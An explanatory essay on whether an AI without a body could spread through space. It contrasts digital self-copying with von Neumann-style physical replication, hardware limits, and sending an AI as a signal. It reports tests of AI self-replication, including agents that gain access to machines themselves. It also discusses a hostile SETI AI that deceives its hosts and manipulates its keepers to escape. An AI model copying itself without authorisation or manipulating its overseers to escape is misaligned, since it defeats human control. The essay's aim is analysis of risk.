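# Whether an AI Without a Body Could Spread Through Space: Digital Copying and Physical Expansion

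## Two meanings of self-replication

The term "self-replication" covers two different processes. In digital copying, a program writes itself and its data onto an existing computer and starts running there. In physical self-replication, a machine or factory makes another of itself, computers included, from raw materials and energy. An artificial intelligence (AI) is a computer program, so it can copy itself onto another computer almost instantly, but this creates no new computers, power stations or spacecraft. Some people conclude from the speed of digital copying that a capable enough AI could soon fill the galaxy, which treats the two processes as one.

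People who study self-replicating machines have long made this distinction. *From Idea to Reality*, a book chapter on work from the 1940s and 1950s, calls the software kind "logical" self-reproduction and treats the physical kind as a separate and harder undertaking. Nils Aall Barricelli ran the first computer experiments with logical self-reproduction in 1953, while he was a visiting researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He set up a strip of squares in the computer's memory, each one empty or holding a small whole number, under rules that let a number copy itself into another square if a suitable "helper" number was nearby. Over thousands of generations, groups of numbers that helped one another multiplied, mutated and picked up parasites, but the process produced no new hardware.

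Physical self-replication requires more than digital copying. According to the engineering paper *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods*, it needs "constructive metabolic processes", meaning the machine has to take in matter and energy and use them to build more of itself, as an organism does when it feeds and grows.

### What "disembodied" means

An AI without a body still depends on matter. The physicist Rolf Landauer wrote that information is "inevitably tied to a physical representation", and therefore to the laws of physics and "the parts available in the universe". A stored program is a pattern of electric charges or magnetised spots, and running it involves switching currents in chips that draw electricity and give off heat. Digital copying is also a physical event, but it only changes the state of memory cells that already exist on the receiving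 computer.

A disembodied intelligence is an intelligent program that runs on hardware but has no machinery of its own for moving, making or repairing things. A program that starts this way can later acquire some means of acting on the world by gaining control of robots or persuading people to build things for it. How fast it could do so depends on robots, factories and people, and the speed of copying determines very little about any of them.

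### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

The mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he gave in Pasadena in September 1948. His design for such a machine makes it fairly easy to see what digital copying leaves out.

Living things can produce offspring as complex as themselves, but machines seemed unable to. A machine that builds another must contain a full description of it, plus the equipment to carry out that description, so one would expect each machine to be simpler than the one that built it. Von Neumann based his solution on the work of the logician Alan Turing, who had shown in the 1930s that a single "universal" computing machine can imitate any other if given a description of it. Turing's machines could only output marked tape, whereas von Neumann needed machines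 that could build other machines.

He imagined about a dozen kinds of elementary part, floating in large numbers in a reservoir, and composed from them a system with four components:

- The constructor, A, takes a description of any machine, gathers parts from the reservoir and assembles that machine.
- The description, I, is a string of instructions. It is itself an assembly of parts and does the job of a tape.
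- The copier, B, produces a duplicate of any description it receives. Von Neumann called it "nothing more subtle" than a device that reads a punched tape and punches an identical one.
- The controller, C, switches the constructor and the copier on in the right order.

In one cycle, C first has A build the machine that I describes. C then has B duplicate I, and puts the duplicate inside the new machine. Finally C detaches the new machine and sets it loose. So far the system can build anything that has a description. To make it reproduce, write D for A, B and C together, and supply the description of D itself, I_D. One turn of the cycle then gives:

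D + I_D + parts from the reservoir → 2 × (D + I_D)

The offspring has everything the parent had, including the description, so it can run the cycle again. A reads the description as instructions, while B copies it without interpreting it. Because the design uses the description in these two ways, the description doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would lead to an infinite regress. Von Neumann also pointed out that the description may cover D plus another machine, F, in which case the system makes both a copy of itself and an F. In a system designed for interstellar travel, F would be the spacecraft.

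An AI that copies itself does only B's part of this process. The program reads out its own files, a network carries them, and another computer writes an identical set. The amount of physical machinery stays the same, so an operator with 1,000 computers and one copy of the program ends up with 1,000 computers and two copies. Chip plants, assembly lines and building crews did the constructor's job earlier, under human direction.

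The files are not an I_D either. They contain the program's code and its weights, the numbers that training produced, but no plans for the chips, the electrical transformers or the cooling plant. An AI might well hold a great deal of information about making chips, which in von Neumann's terms would be part of the description of D. It would still need an A to carry out that description.

### Viruses and cells

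Computer viruses show how far a program can spread by copying alone. Cohen (1987) defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include "a possibly evolved copy of itself". Each infected program may infect others, so the number of infected programs can grow. Everything the virus needs is already in place, including the permissions, because in Cohen's account it spreads using the authorizations of the users whose programs it infects. Spafford reported in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* that some scientists later began to ask whether such programs count as living things.

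If computer viruses self-replicate, they resemble the biological viruses they are named after. Danchin (2008), in *Bacteria as computers making computers*, describes a biological virus as an autonomous piece of program that needs a living cell as its machine to multiply. A cell has both program and machine. In Danchin's terms, the program replicates, meaning that it is copied as exactly as possible, while the machine reproduces, meaning that the cell builds a new one that may differ somewhat. Computers can only replicate programs. Danchin writes that "Computers do not make computers", though at one point he adds a "yet".

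Cells closely match von Neumann's design, which he proposed five years before the structure of DNA was discovered. In *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*, Solé, Kempes and colleagues (2024) match each component of the design to its counterpart in the cell. The constructor corresponds to the machinery that makes proteins, above all the ribosome, which assembles them from instructions in RNA. DNA holds the description, enzymes copy it, and the cell's control mechanisms determine when each step happens.

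Copying the description is also the cheap part of the business. Solé and colleagues give a formula for the least power that physics allows for copying a genome:

W = k_B × T × L × ln(n) / t

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature, L the number of letters in the genome, n the size of the alphabet (four for DNA) and t the time between divisions. For a typical bacterium, with five million letters and about 1,000 seconds between divisions, the formula gives roughly 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ watts at room temperature. The whole bacterium uses about 10⁻¹² watts, some 35,000 times as much. The comparison is rough, since real cells use more than the minimum energy for copying and also use energy for things other than building. Still, the gap is large enough to leave little doubt that most of the energy needed to make a cell goes into building it rather than copying its genome.

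A defender of the galactic inference could cite von Neumann, who said that the copier performs "the fundamental act of reproduction" because it does what cells do when they duplicate their genes. The defender could also cite an experiment, reported by Danchin, in which researchers transplanted the entire genome of one bacterial species into a cell of another, and the recipient's descendants lived and multiplied as the donor species. The genome is only a description, but it converted a working machine, the cell, into the kind of machine it described. By analogy, an AI would not need its own constructor if it could take over the one that already exists, human industry.

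The analogy is fair, but the transplanted genome entered a cell that had ribosomes, membranes and a food supply, and that could already make another cell. An AI that arrives in a data centre has computers, but not the equipment that makes them. That equipment is in other buildings, often in other countries, and much of it works only because people operate and repair it. Judging whether a program could take control of all of it, and how quickly, requires evidence about industry, which neither von Neumann's theorem nor the bacterial experiment provides.

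### The half of the problem that von Neumann set aside

Von Neumann's proof about self-replication assumes parts whose behaviour is already known, so it is narrower than the proof that self-replicating machines are possible, which people sometimes credit to him. At the start of his 1948 lecture, he divided the study of organisms into how the elementary parts work inside and how they combine into a whole. He took up only the second, treating each part as a black box. In a lecture at the University of Illinois in December 1949, he said this method had "thrown half of the problem out the window", and that "it may be the more important half". The discarded half was how the parts are made up of real things, down to molecules and elementary particles.

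The reservoir matters here because its parts drifted about ready-made and in unlimited supply, so the machine never had to find ore, smelt it, or purify silicon. Von Neumann listed eight kinds of part in talks he gave in June 1948, according to listeners' notes and memories. Four handled signals; the others were a rigid girder, an organ that welds, an organ that cuts, and a muscle that contracts on command. He also left fuel for later, thinking he might add a battery to the list. *From Idea to Reality* notes that the design could not maintain itself, so any damage from outside could easily stop it.

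He also warned that if the elementary parts are too large and have too many abilities built in, "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it". The warning applies to AI. If the list of parts includes a working data centre with electricity, an AI can replicate easily, because that part already contains everything difficult. The claim that software can self-replicate assumes a parts list of about this kind.

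Physical self-replication is possible, since bacteria copy themselves from simple chemicals about every twenty minutes in good conditions. The theorem removes the logical objection that offspring must be simpler than their parents, but it doesn't establish how much mining, refining and machining is needed to turn rock into parts. Engineers measure how much of this work a replicating system can do by its closure, the share of its own parts and materials that it can make.

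Self-replication proved laborious even in the abstract. Von Neumann's second model represented the machine as a pattern of cells on a grid, and one machine with its description would have filled around 200,000 cells. The first implementation, somewhat simplified, did not appear until 1995. Its machine had a body of 6,329 cells and a description of 145,315 cells, and it took 63 billion steps to reproduce once. This was also logical self-reproduction, since the pattern made a second pattern inside one computer.

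### The von Neumann probe

A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that travels to another star system and builds copies of itself there from local material. The copies leave for further stars and do the same. The idea is attractive because the number of probes can grow exponentially, while the home civilisation has to build and launch only the first. If each generation has twice as many probes as the last, a single probe has more than 100 billion descendants in the 37th generation, or about one for every star in the Milky Way by a low estimate. The physicist Frank Tipler based a well-known argument about extraterrestrial life on such machines.

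In the terms of von Neumann's 1948 lecture, a self-replicating probe needs a constructor, a description, a copier and a controller, plus the spacecraft itself, which corresponds to F in the lecture. It must also make its own parts, a problem von Neumann set aside, because another planetary system has no supply of finished ones. An AI could serve as the controller and might do much of the design work behind the description. The copier is a solved problem. The constructor remains unsolved, and the rapid copying of software on Earth does not provide one.

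### A claim to test

The inference from digital copying to spreading through the galaxy is too vague to check. A more precise version, invented here for illustration, is that an AI able to reach every suitable data centre within days could have probes on the way to nearby stars within ten years. This version is easier to defend because the probes only have to depart by then, not arrive. It also assumes that the AI would pursue the project. The first of the steps below would take days, and everything else needed before departure would have to happen in the rest of the ten years.

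1. The program copies itself onto the suitable computers that already exist.
2. It gets a route off Earth, either as a signal to some receiver that can run it or, as the claim has it, aboard a spacecraft.
3. The computers on Earth, and the power supply behind them, keep working for as long as the project takes, with or without human labour.
4. Industry on Earth grows large enough to build and launch what the project needs.
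5. Factories that can copy themselves from local materials work away from Earth, and at least one design is compact enough for a probe to carry.
6. A probe reaches a speed that will take it to a nearby star in an acceptable time, and can slow down when it gets there.

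## How far an AI could spread by copying itself onto existing computers

The ten-year claim starts with the program copying itself onto every suitable existing computer within days, which is a reasonable guess at the time needed. The copying would then stall, because each running copy occupies hardware and the world has a limited amount of it. The number of copies running at that point would depend on how much hardware one copy uses and how much exists, and there are decent estimates of both.

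### What one running copy needs

Running a copy of an AI takes much more than the disk space needed to store it. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives figures for Kimi K2.6, the most capable openly downloadable model in May 2026. Its trillion weights, at four bits each, fill 500 gigabytes, which an ordinary hard drive can hold. To run the model at a useful speed, though, its operator has to load the weights into the fast memory attached to accelerator chips, the specialised processors that do AI's arithmetic. Epoch assumes a rack of 72 Nvidia chips with 13.4 terabytes of this memory in total, or about 186 gigabytes per chip, so one set of weights takes up three chips. Each task the model is working on also needs memory, about 280 megabytes for a text of 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

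The chips also need electricity. One AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips alone, so running the three chips takes about six kilowatts. The network connection is less of a problem, because moving 500 gigabytes in an hour takes a link of about 1.1 gigabits per second, which is ordinary between data centres.

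Finally, the program needs the chip owners' permission, money to rent the chips, or a way to use them without consent. Epoch AI found that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Most of the world's AI computing power is also in the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the country's share of the computing power delivered since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%.

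Smaller models are much easier to fit on existing computers. One with 32 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at four bits per weight and fits on a single chip with plenty of room left. But the claim is about an AI able to plan an interstellar expedition, and a model that capable may well be larger than Kimi K2.6.

### The limit on running copies

The number of copies that can run at once has a simple upper bound:

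N ≤ C / c

N is the number of running copies, C is the installed computing capacity, and c is the computing power that one copy uses. Memory and electricity impose bounds of the same form, and the lowest bound limits the number of copies. In practice, C overstates the usable capacity because the program can use only the part it can access.

Suppose that each copy needs one server, that a transfer takes an hour, and that a million servers are available to the AI. Every copy makes one more copy each hour. After ten hours there are 1,024 copies. After twenty there would be 1,048,576, slightly more than the servers can hold, so the AI fills them during the twentieth hour by adding almost half a million copies.

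From then on, each new copy needs a new server. If the number of servers grows 2.6-fold in a year, as the world's AI computing capacity did in the year to mid-2026, builders at first add about 2,600 a day, or 110 an hour. The number of copies then takes almost nine months to double, about 6,000 times as long as the earlier doubling time of one hour.

Other assumptions change the result little. With ten million servers instead of one million, the copies fill them in 24 hours. If each transfer takes a day, they fill a million servers in 20 days. The program might also gain access to more servers later, which would raise the limit on its spread, but only up to the total number that exist.

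An AI could exceed this limit by starting more copies than the hardware can properly support, but it would get no more work done. In Epoch AI's model of the 72-chip rack, total output rises as the rack takes on more tasks, up to about 870 tasks with texts of 8,000 tokens each, or about 130 with texts of 25,000 tokens. Beyond that point, total output stays flat and every task runs more slowly. The number of copies also depends on what is counted, because hundreds of tasks can share one loaded set of weights. Counting each task as a copy gives a far larger number than counting sets of weights, even though the rack is doing the same work.

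The best objection to the formula is that c can fall, because engineers keep finding ways to get more out of each chip. For example, in speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them together. Epoch estimates that this raises total throughput by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Epoch also expects smaller and cheaper models to catch up quickly with today's best. An AI that is good at programming could presumably speed this up, and its improvements would reach every server as fast as the files could be sent.

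Greater efficiency would raise the limit on the number of copies. If the AI in the example cut its computing needs to a tenth, ten copies would fit on each server, and the total could grow from one million to ten million. At one doubling per hour, that would take three or four more hours, after which growth would stall again. To keep doubling every hour this way, the AI would have to halve its needs every hour, and it would still be running on the same million servers.

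### How many suitable chips exist

The assumed million servers would make up something like two-fifths of all the AI hardware on Earth. According to Epoch AI, the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. With eight chips to a server, a common arrangement, a million servers would hold 8 million chips, or 40% of that total. An estimate based on the chips needed to run Kimi K2.6 gives a similar share. Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million of its GB200 and GB300 chips by the same date, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. At three chips for each set of weights, they could hold about 1.1 million sets.

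Chips differ a lot in speed, so Epoch AI usually measures the stock in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

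The stock of AI chips is growing fast. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that it grew roughly sixfold in 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the computing power of the whole stock grew 2.6-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2026. At that rate, the roughly 12 million H100-equivalents sold by mid-2025 would have grown to about 31 million a year later.

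Li's headline figure is higher because it measures how many AI agents the chips could serve at once. That depends on memory and on how fast data moves between chips, and Nvidia's newer designs are much better at both. This is arguably the more relevant number for the limit on copies, and it implies a doubling time of about five and a half months. However, it may overstate the hardware's performance. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a summary of the work on a Russian technology site, reports that when Epoch checked its calculation for one of the newest chips against a real model, the chip delivered about half the predicted throughput. Epoch also expects the growth to slow, since the next generation of chips is a smaller improvement than the last.

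Even the fastest of these rates is thousands of times slower than the hourly doubling in the example.

### What tests of self-replication have measured

We have so far assumed that an AI could copy itself without help. Several groups have tested this, but they define success narrowly, as copying onto machines that already exist. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a February 2026 technical report, defines self-replication as an agent putting a complete working replica of itself, meaning its weights, its code and the software it runs on, "onto other machines or clusters without human supervision".

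The subject drew wide attention in December 2024, when researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that AI systems built on openly available models had copied themselves without human help. A review by Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, judged a 2025 paper from the same group to be weak evidence that models can copy themselves. That paper did not show the whole process from start to finish.

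In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, which tests replication as a set of smaller tasks. A model can attempt each task separately, whereas outside the laboratory a failure at one stage would prevent it from trying the next. Uuk and colleagues read the results as weak evidence that models can't replicate autonomously, because the models fell short on some of the tasks. With one study for and one against, they rated the case for autonomous replication "speculative". They add that neither study showed a model replicating over a sustained period while having to find its own resources and scale up its own computing power.

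That rating appeared in October 2026 but covers models released up to mid-2025, and the scores have been changing quickly. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, shows that the success rate on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tests took place in controlled environments. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions at that time, partly because they had trouble gaining and keeping access to new computers. It had also seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

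In earlier end-to-end tests of self-replication, researchers gave the agent access to the target machine. With that access, a model with 32 billion weights succeeded 70% of the time. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes the first test in which the agent had to gain access itself before copying over everything it needed to run.

Together, the results make it reasonable to assume that a capable AI can copy itself, or soon will be able to. None of the groups tested whether an AI can make hardware. Each test began with computers that people had built, connected and supplied with power, and ended with the same number of computers. A model that scored 100% on every test would still face the limit N ≤ C / c.

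### What extra copies are good for

One advantage of copying is redundancy. If an AI's weights are stored on machines in many buildings and countries, a fire or power cut at one site does not end the program. The copies don't have to be running for this to work. Each takes up 500 gigabytes of disk space and needs no accelerator chips until someone or something starts it, so the limit on running copies hardly affects stored ones.

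Working on many tasks at once is a bigger gain. Epoch estimates that the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could together produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second with Kimi K2.6, depending on how much text each task involves. At 35 tokens a second per task, the slowest pace Epoch allows, they could run 14 million to 570 million tasks in parallel. The low end applies to the long texts typical of agents' work. Even 14 million is about half the number of software engineers in the world, and those chips provided less than half of the world's AI computing power at the time.

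Skills also spread quickly. Once a model has learned a task, its operator can give every other copy the same skill by sending the updated weights to all the other servers, which takes about as long as one transfer. By contrast, a hospital that wants another surgeon has to wait years while one trains.

Copying could shorten any part of the project that consists of thinking, such as designing a probe or planning a mine. It doesn't add chips, power stations or robots, and each running copy uses some of the existing chips and electricity. A chip running a copy draws its full 1,000 watts, while an idle chip draws little. Few chips are idle, so a new copy would usually displace work that someone is paying for.

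### Earning money to buy more hardware

Someone defending the ten-year claim could answer that the copies need not build anything themselves. Millions of capable copies working without sleep could earn a great deal of money and spend it on chips. The AI would run more copies on the new chips, earn more, and buy more chips.

Something like this is already happening, with companies controlling the money. Customers pay for work done by copies of AI models, and the companies spend much of the revenue on computing power. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that the annualized revenue of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first four months of 2026. Five large technology companies planned to invest almost $700 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure.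 The stock of chips grew more slowly than Anthropic's revenue, taking about a year to grow 2.6-fold, which suggests that money can't be turned into chips as quickly as software can be copied.

Chip production limits how fast the supply of computing power can grow. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips. It reportedly turned down requests for more capacity from Nvidia and Broadcom, two of its most important customers. Building a new plant takes two to four years and sometimes longer. Customers have already reserved all the output of a TSMC plant in Arizona that is not yet under construction. According to CNAS, long-term contracts tie up so much capacity that more is "unavailable at any price". Memory is also scarce, and the head of SK Hynix, one of the three main producers, has said that the shortage could last until 2030.

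A rich AI could still get chips sooner by outbidding other users. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents from its competitor xAI, and part of a second one. Epoch AI puts the price at up to $15 billion a year. Deals like this can give a program a large amount of computing power within weeks. In the formula, they raise the share of C open to the program without changing C itself.

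The defender's better reply is that some of the delay comes from human caution. TSMC and the memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though demand for AI was surging, because earlier booms had left them with plants they could not fill. An AI with enough money could take on that risk by paying for new plants in advance. It might also help to design and run the plants better. CNAS's account suggests that doing this in 2023 would have brought real gains. But paying in advance would do much less to shorten the work than to start it earlier, because the plants would still need clean rooms, which take years to build, and 165-ton lithography machines that come from one company, ASML in the Netherlands.

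Copies can spend the money they earn on more hardware, but that hardware comes from factories that people run, so the AI can expand only as fast as those factories can supply it. Even this slower growth would add up over a decade. If the stock of AI computing power kept growing 2.6-fold every year, it would be about 14,000 times as large after ten years, and the maximum number of copies would rise with it. Epoch doubts that the present pace can last under ordinary economic conditions. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Once the leading AI companies have absorbed most of the existing supply, keeping up their recent fourfold annual growth would require that spending to more than double every year. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI "starts to dramatically accelerate economic growth". Chip plants and power stations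 would have to expand faster too.

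## Sending an AI to another star as a signal

An AI could leave Earth without a spacecraft, because its files can travel as radio waves or laser light. A signal would reach Proxima Centauri, the star nearest to the Sun, in 4.2 years, while a probe moving at a tenth of the speed of light would take 42 years.

The roboticist Hans Moravec described this kind of travel in his book *Mind Children* (1988). In *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from the book, he imagines a robot surgeon that replaces a human brain layer by layer with a simulation, until the whole mind is a computer program. The mind can then be sent anywhere data can, for instance between planets by laser. Moravec's most exotic example is a trip to a neutron star, the extremely dense remnant of a dead star. The traveller builds a robot there out of the star's material, transmits a copy of their mind into it, and later beams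 the mind home with its new memories. Moravec barely explains how the robot would be built, although this is by far the hardest part of the trip.

### Why a signal costs less than a ship

The electrical engineer Louis Scheffer examines the cost of this idea in *Machine Intelligence, the Cost of Interstellar Travel and Fermi Paradox* (1994). He assumes that machine intelligence is possible and that its computers resemble today's in some fundamental respects, presumably that a program can move from one machine to another without loss. If so, an intelligence can travel as data. Scheffer calculates that sending it by radio, including the cost of energy and antennas, is many orders of magnitude cheaper than moving matter.

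He then applies this to Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations if intelligent life is common. Because travelling as data takes so few resources, he argues, a young society has a strong incentive to join an existing galactic civilisation instead of colonising the galaxy itself. Each galaxy therefore probably has at most one advanced civilisation, which may well have unified goals. This weakens the paradox, which is hardest to resolve when there are many independent civilisations and any one of them could have colonised everything.

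A rough calculation, separate from Scheffer's own, supports his claim about cost. The least energy a radio transmitter needs to send one bit is:

E = k_B × T × ln(2) × λ² × d² / (A₁ × A₂)

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant, T the noise temperature of the receiver, λ the wavelength, d the distance, and A₁ and A₂ the areas of the two dishes. Marcus Leech's *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis* uses a wavelength of 3 centimetres and dishes the size of the 305-metre Arecibo telescope. With those values, a receiver noise temperature of 20 kelvin and a distance of 4.2 light-years, the minimum is about 0.05 joules per bit. Real equipment needs more energy than the minimum, so this estimate allows ten times as much.

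A model with a trillion parameters (weights), stored at two bytes each, is 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Sending it would take about 8 × 10¹² joules, or 2.3 gigawatt-hours. Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, estimate that a spacecraft carrying as much computing power as a human brain would have a mass of dozens to hundreds of tons in the 2050s. A 100-tonne craft at a tenth of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of 4.5 × 10¹⁹ joules, over five million times the energy needed to send the model, not counting engine losses or the energy needed to slow down.

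Some researchers dispute that sending information by radio takes less energy than sending it as matter. Christopher Rose and Gregory Wright argued in *Nature* in 2004 that physical messages are highly energy efficient, according to WINLAB, a research laboratory at Rutgers University. Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006) reports the physicist Richard Carrigan's estimate that a ball of DNA 5 millimetres across could store 25 exabytes, about 12 million times the size of the model. Carrigan found that radio and matter need about the same energy per bit if the matter travels at a hundred-thousandth of the speed of light. At that speed, it would take 420,000 years to reach the nearest star.

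Given the radio energy calculated above, though, matter can compete with radio at far higher speeds. A two-terabyte memory card weighs less than a gram and could hold the entire model. At a tenth of the speed of light, one gram has kinetic energy equal to about a twentieth of the energy of the radio message. Most of the energy saved by sending a radio signal instead of a 100-tonne ship therefore comes from leaving the computer behind, rather than from using radio. Both the memory card and the radio signal would be useless on arrival without a computer there.

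### How long the transmission takes

The trillion-parameter model takes about 507 years to send at 1 kilobit per second and about 185 days at 1 megabit per second. The travel time of light comes on top. Published figures for interstellar links fall on both sides of these rates:

- In 1974, astronomers sent a short message from Arecibo towards the stars at 10 bits per second, according to Universe Today's *What is the Arecibo message*.
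- The website Centauri Dreams works through a laser link with 20 colour channels, each sending about ten pulses a second that carry ten bits apiece, or 2,000 bits per second in all.
- Leech accepts Carrigan's figure of about 100 kilobits per second for radio between two Arecibo-sized dishes.
- *What Do You Say to An Extraterrestrial?*, an article on Space.com, puts the possible rate at a megabyte per second for microwaves and up to a gigabyte per second for infrared light.

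| Link | Rate | Time to send the model |
|---|---|---|
| Arecibo message | 10 bits/s | 51,000 years |
| Laser example, Centauri Dreams | 2 kilobits/s | 254 years |
| Arecibo-sized dishes, Leech | 100 kilobits/s | 5 years |
| Microwave, *What Do You Say to An Extraterrestrial?* | 8 megabits/s | 23 days |
| Infrared, *What Do You Say to An Extraterrestrial?* | 8 gigabits/s | 33 minutes |

Engineers have demonstrated fast laser links only inside the Solar System. In April 2024, NASA's Psyche spacecraft sent data to Earth at 25 megabits per second from about 226 million kilometres away, roughly the average distance to Mars. That link would carry the model in about a week. But Proxima Centauri is about 177,000 times farther away, and the received power falls with the square of the distance. The same equipment would deliver about one bit every 21 minutes, and sending the model would take more than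 600 million years.

Larger equipment could close most of this gap. Psyche's laser had an average power of 4 watts and transmitted through a 22-centimetre telescope to a 5.1-metre receiver on the ground. With a one-megawatt laser and a 10-metre telescope at each end, simple scaling gives about 1.6 megabits per second from Proxima's distance. This figure is optimistic because it ignores the difficulty of aiming such a narrow beam and the glare of the star behind the transmitter. Still, a megabit per second seems achievable with large enough equipment, and it would put the total time to Proxima at about 4.7 years. Reaching the gigabyte per second would require a link about 5,000 times faster than the 1.6-megabit one.

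The sender could also choose a smaller program. The 16-gigabyte model mentioned earlier would take about four years even at 1 kilobit per second. It could arrive first and then manage the reception of the larger one. All of these times assume that somebody or something is collecting the bits.

### What has to be waiting at the other end

The receiving end needs a dish or telescope of the assumed size, pointed at the sender, tuned to the right wavelength and recording continuously. For the Arecibo-sized dishes in Leech's example, the beam is only 0.007 degrees wide, so both ends must track each other precisely.

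The recording is then a string of ones and zeros, and if the sender has compressed it well, it looks much like noise. A receiver built by the sender would already have the decoding scheme, but for a stranger, the sender would have to include lessons in how to read the message. *Algorithmic Communication with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (McConnell, 2004) describes how this could work. The message opens with a primer of true and false statements in arithmetic and logic, such as 1 + 2 = 3, from which the recipient learns what each symbol means. The symbols are the instructions of a simple imaginary computer, which can do arithmetic, compare two numbers, jump to another instruction if a condition holds, and store or recall data. Larger programs combine these instructions. The recipient can write software that imitates the computer or build it from a description of its logic circuits.

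Turing showed that any general-purpose computer with enough memory can in principle run any such program, but a slow computer would be impractical for a large model. If the model uses all its trillion weights for each token, producing one token takes about two trillion operations. A computer that performs a million operations a second would need 23 days per token. Running the model at a useful speed would take about 11 of the chips described in the previous section to hold its two terabytes of weights, and about 22 kilowatts of electricity, including cooling and other equipment. In von Neumann's terms, the signal delivers only a description, so a constructor must already be at the destination or have been there earlier to build the receiver and the computer.

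### Sending the program to strangers

Another civilisation might already have all of this equipment. Researchers have mostly discussed the reverse case, in which humans receive the signal. Carrigan (2004), in *The Ultimate Hacker*, warned that signals found in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) might contain harmful information, and proposed ways to decontaminate them. He doubted the usual reassurance that the peculiarities of our computers protect us.

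Leech replies that a distant sender could not break into computers it has never seen. He considers a buffer overrun, an attack in which too much incoming data spills over into the part of memory that tells the computer what to do next. The attacker must know how the program arranges its memory. Human hackers learn this by studying the program or watching how it responds, but a sender light-years away can only guess. With assumptions that favour the attacker, Leech puts the chance of seizing control at about 1 in 10¹⁷ per attempt. Trying every possibility at 10 kilobytes a second would take 80 million years. The attacker also has to guess an 800-byte program in an unknown machine language, which lowers the chance per attempt to about 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁸. The exact exponent means little, but the conclusion holds for any sender who has to guess blindly.

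An AI sent as a signal could spread if the recipients help it. Turchin's *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI* describes a message with a beacon to attract attention, an introduction to the senders' language, blueprints for a simple computer, a program to run on it, and some bait, such as a promised cure for disease or power over rivals. If many groups have the recording, he argues, at least one of them will probably run the program. In *Mind Children*, Moravec had already described how such a program could fool its hosts, multiply, and use their planet's resources to send copies of itself to further victims. The program would take over existing machinery, as a bacterial genome did when researchers transplanted it into a working cell.

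In *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, Hippke and Learned (2018) argue that nobody could be certain of making an alien message safe. Scientists could print a simple picture and study it on paper, but a complex message needs a computer. If the message is compressed, even the procedure for unpacking it is code. Hippke and Learned imagine running an alien AI on a computer on the Moon, with remote-controlled fusion bombs ready to destroy it. To learn anything, its keepers have to talk to it, which lets it bargain with them. It might offer a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing power, or approach a guard whose daughter is dying. They conclude that the AI will eventually escape as long as it has some chance of doing so in every period.

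That last step holds only if the experiment continues indefinitely and the chance of escape doesn't shrink towards zero. If the chance of escape is 1% each year and the AI's keepers destroy it after five years, there is about a 95% chance that it never escapes. Hippke and Learned themselves think the overall risk is very small, and they strongly encourage people to read any message that arrives.

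An AI leaving Earth would first need a target, and nobody has found another civilisation, so the sender doesn't know where to aim. Even a civilisation that was listening might lose the content. SC Media's *ET could hack internet* reports that Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute answered Carrigan by pointing out that human SETI experiments average the signal, which destroys any message rich in information. The sender would have to keep repeating the program until the listeners noticed it and built a better receiver. At the rates above, this is feasible for one star, since a megabit per second takes about 500 kilowatts. But each additional target needs its own beam or a share of the transmitter's time, and the effort fails if nobody is in range.

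### Sending a builder first

The remaining option is to send a probe that builds the dish, the computers and their power supply from local materials. Hein and Baxter call a probe that can use local resources on a large scale a "Founder". It would travel only as fast as a spacecraft can, but most of its software could be transmitted later. If the trip takes 42 years, transmission of a model at a megabit per second could start as late as 37 years after launch and still finish at about the time the probe arrives. The AI that runs there could therefore be decades newer than the probe.

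How much mass this saves is less clear. Building a chip plant in another planetary system, where sending a question and getting an answer takes more than eight years, may itself require a very capable AI. In that case the probe has to carry a large computer anyway, and the signal only replaces that AI with a better one.

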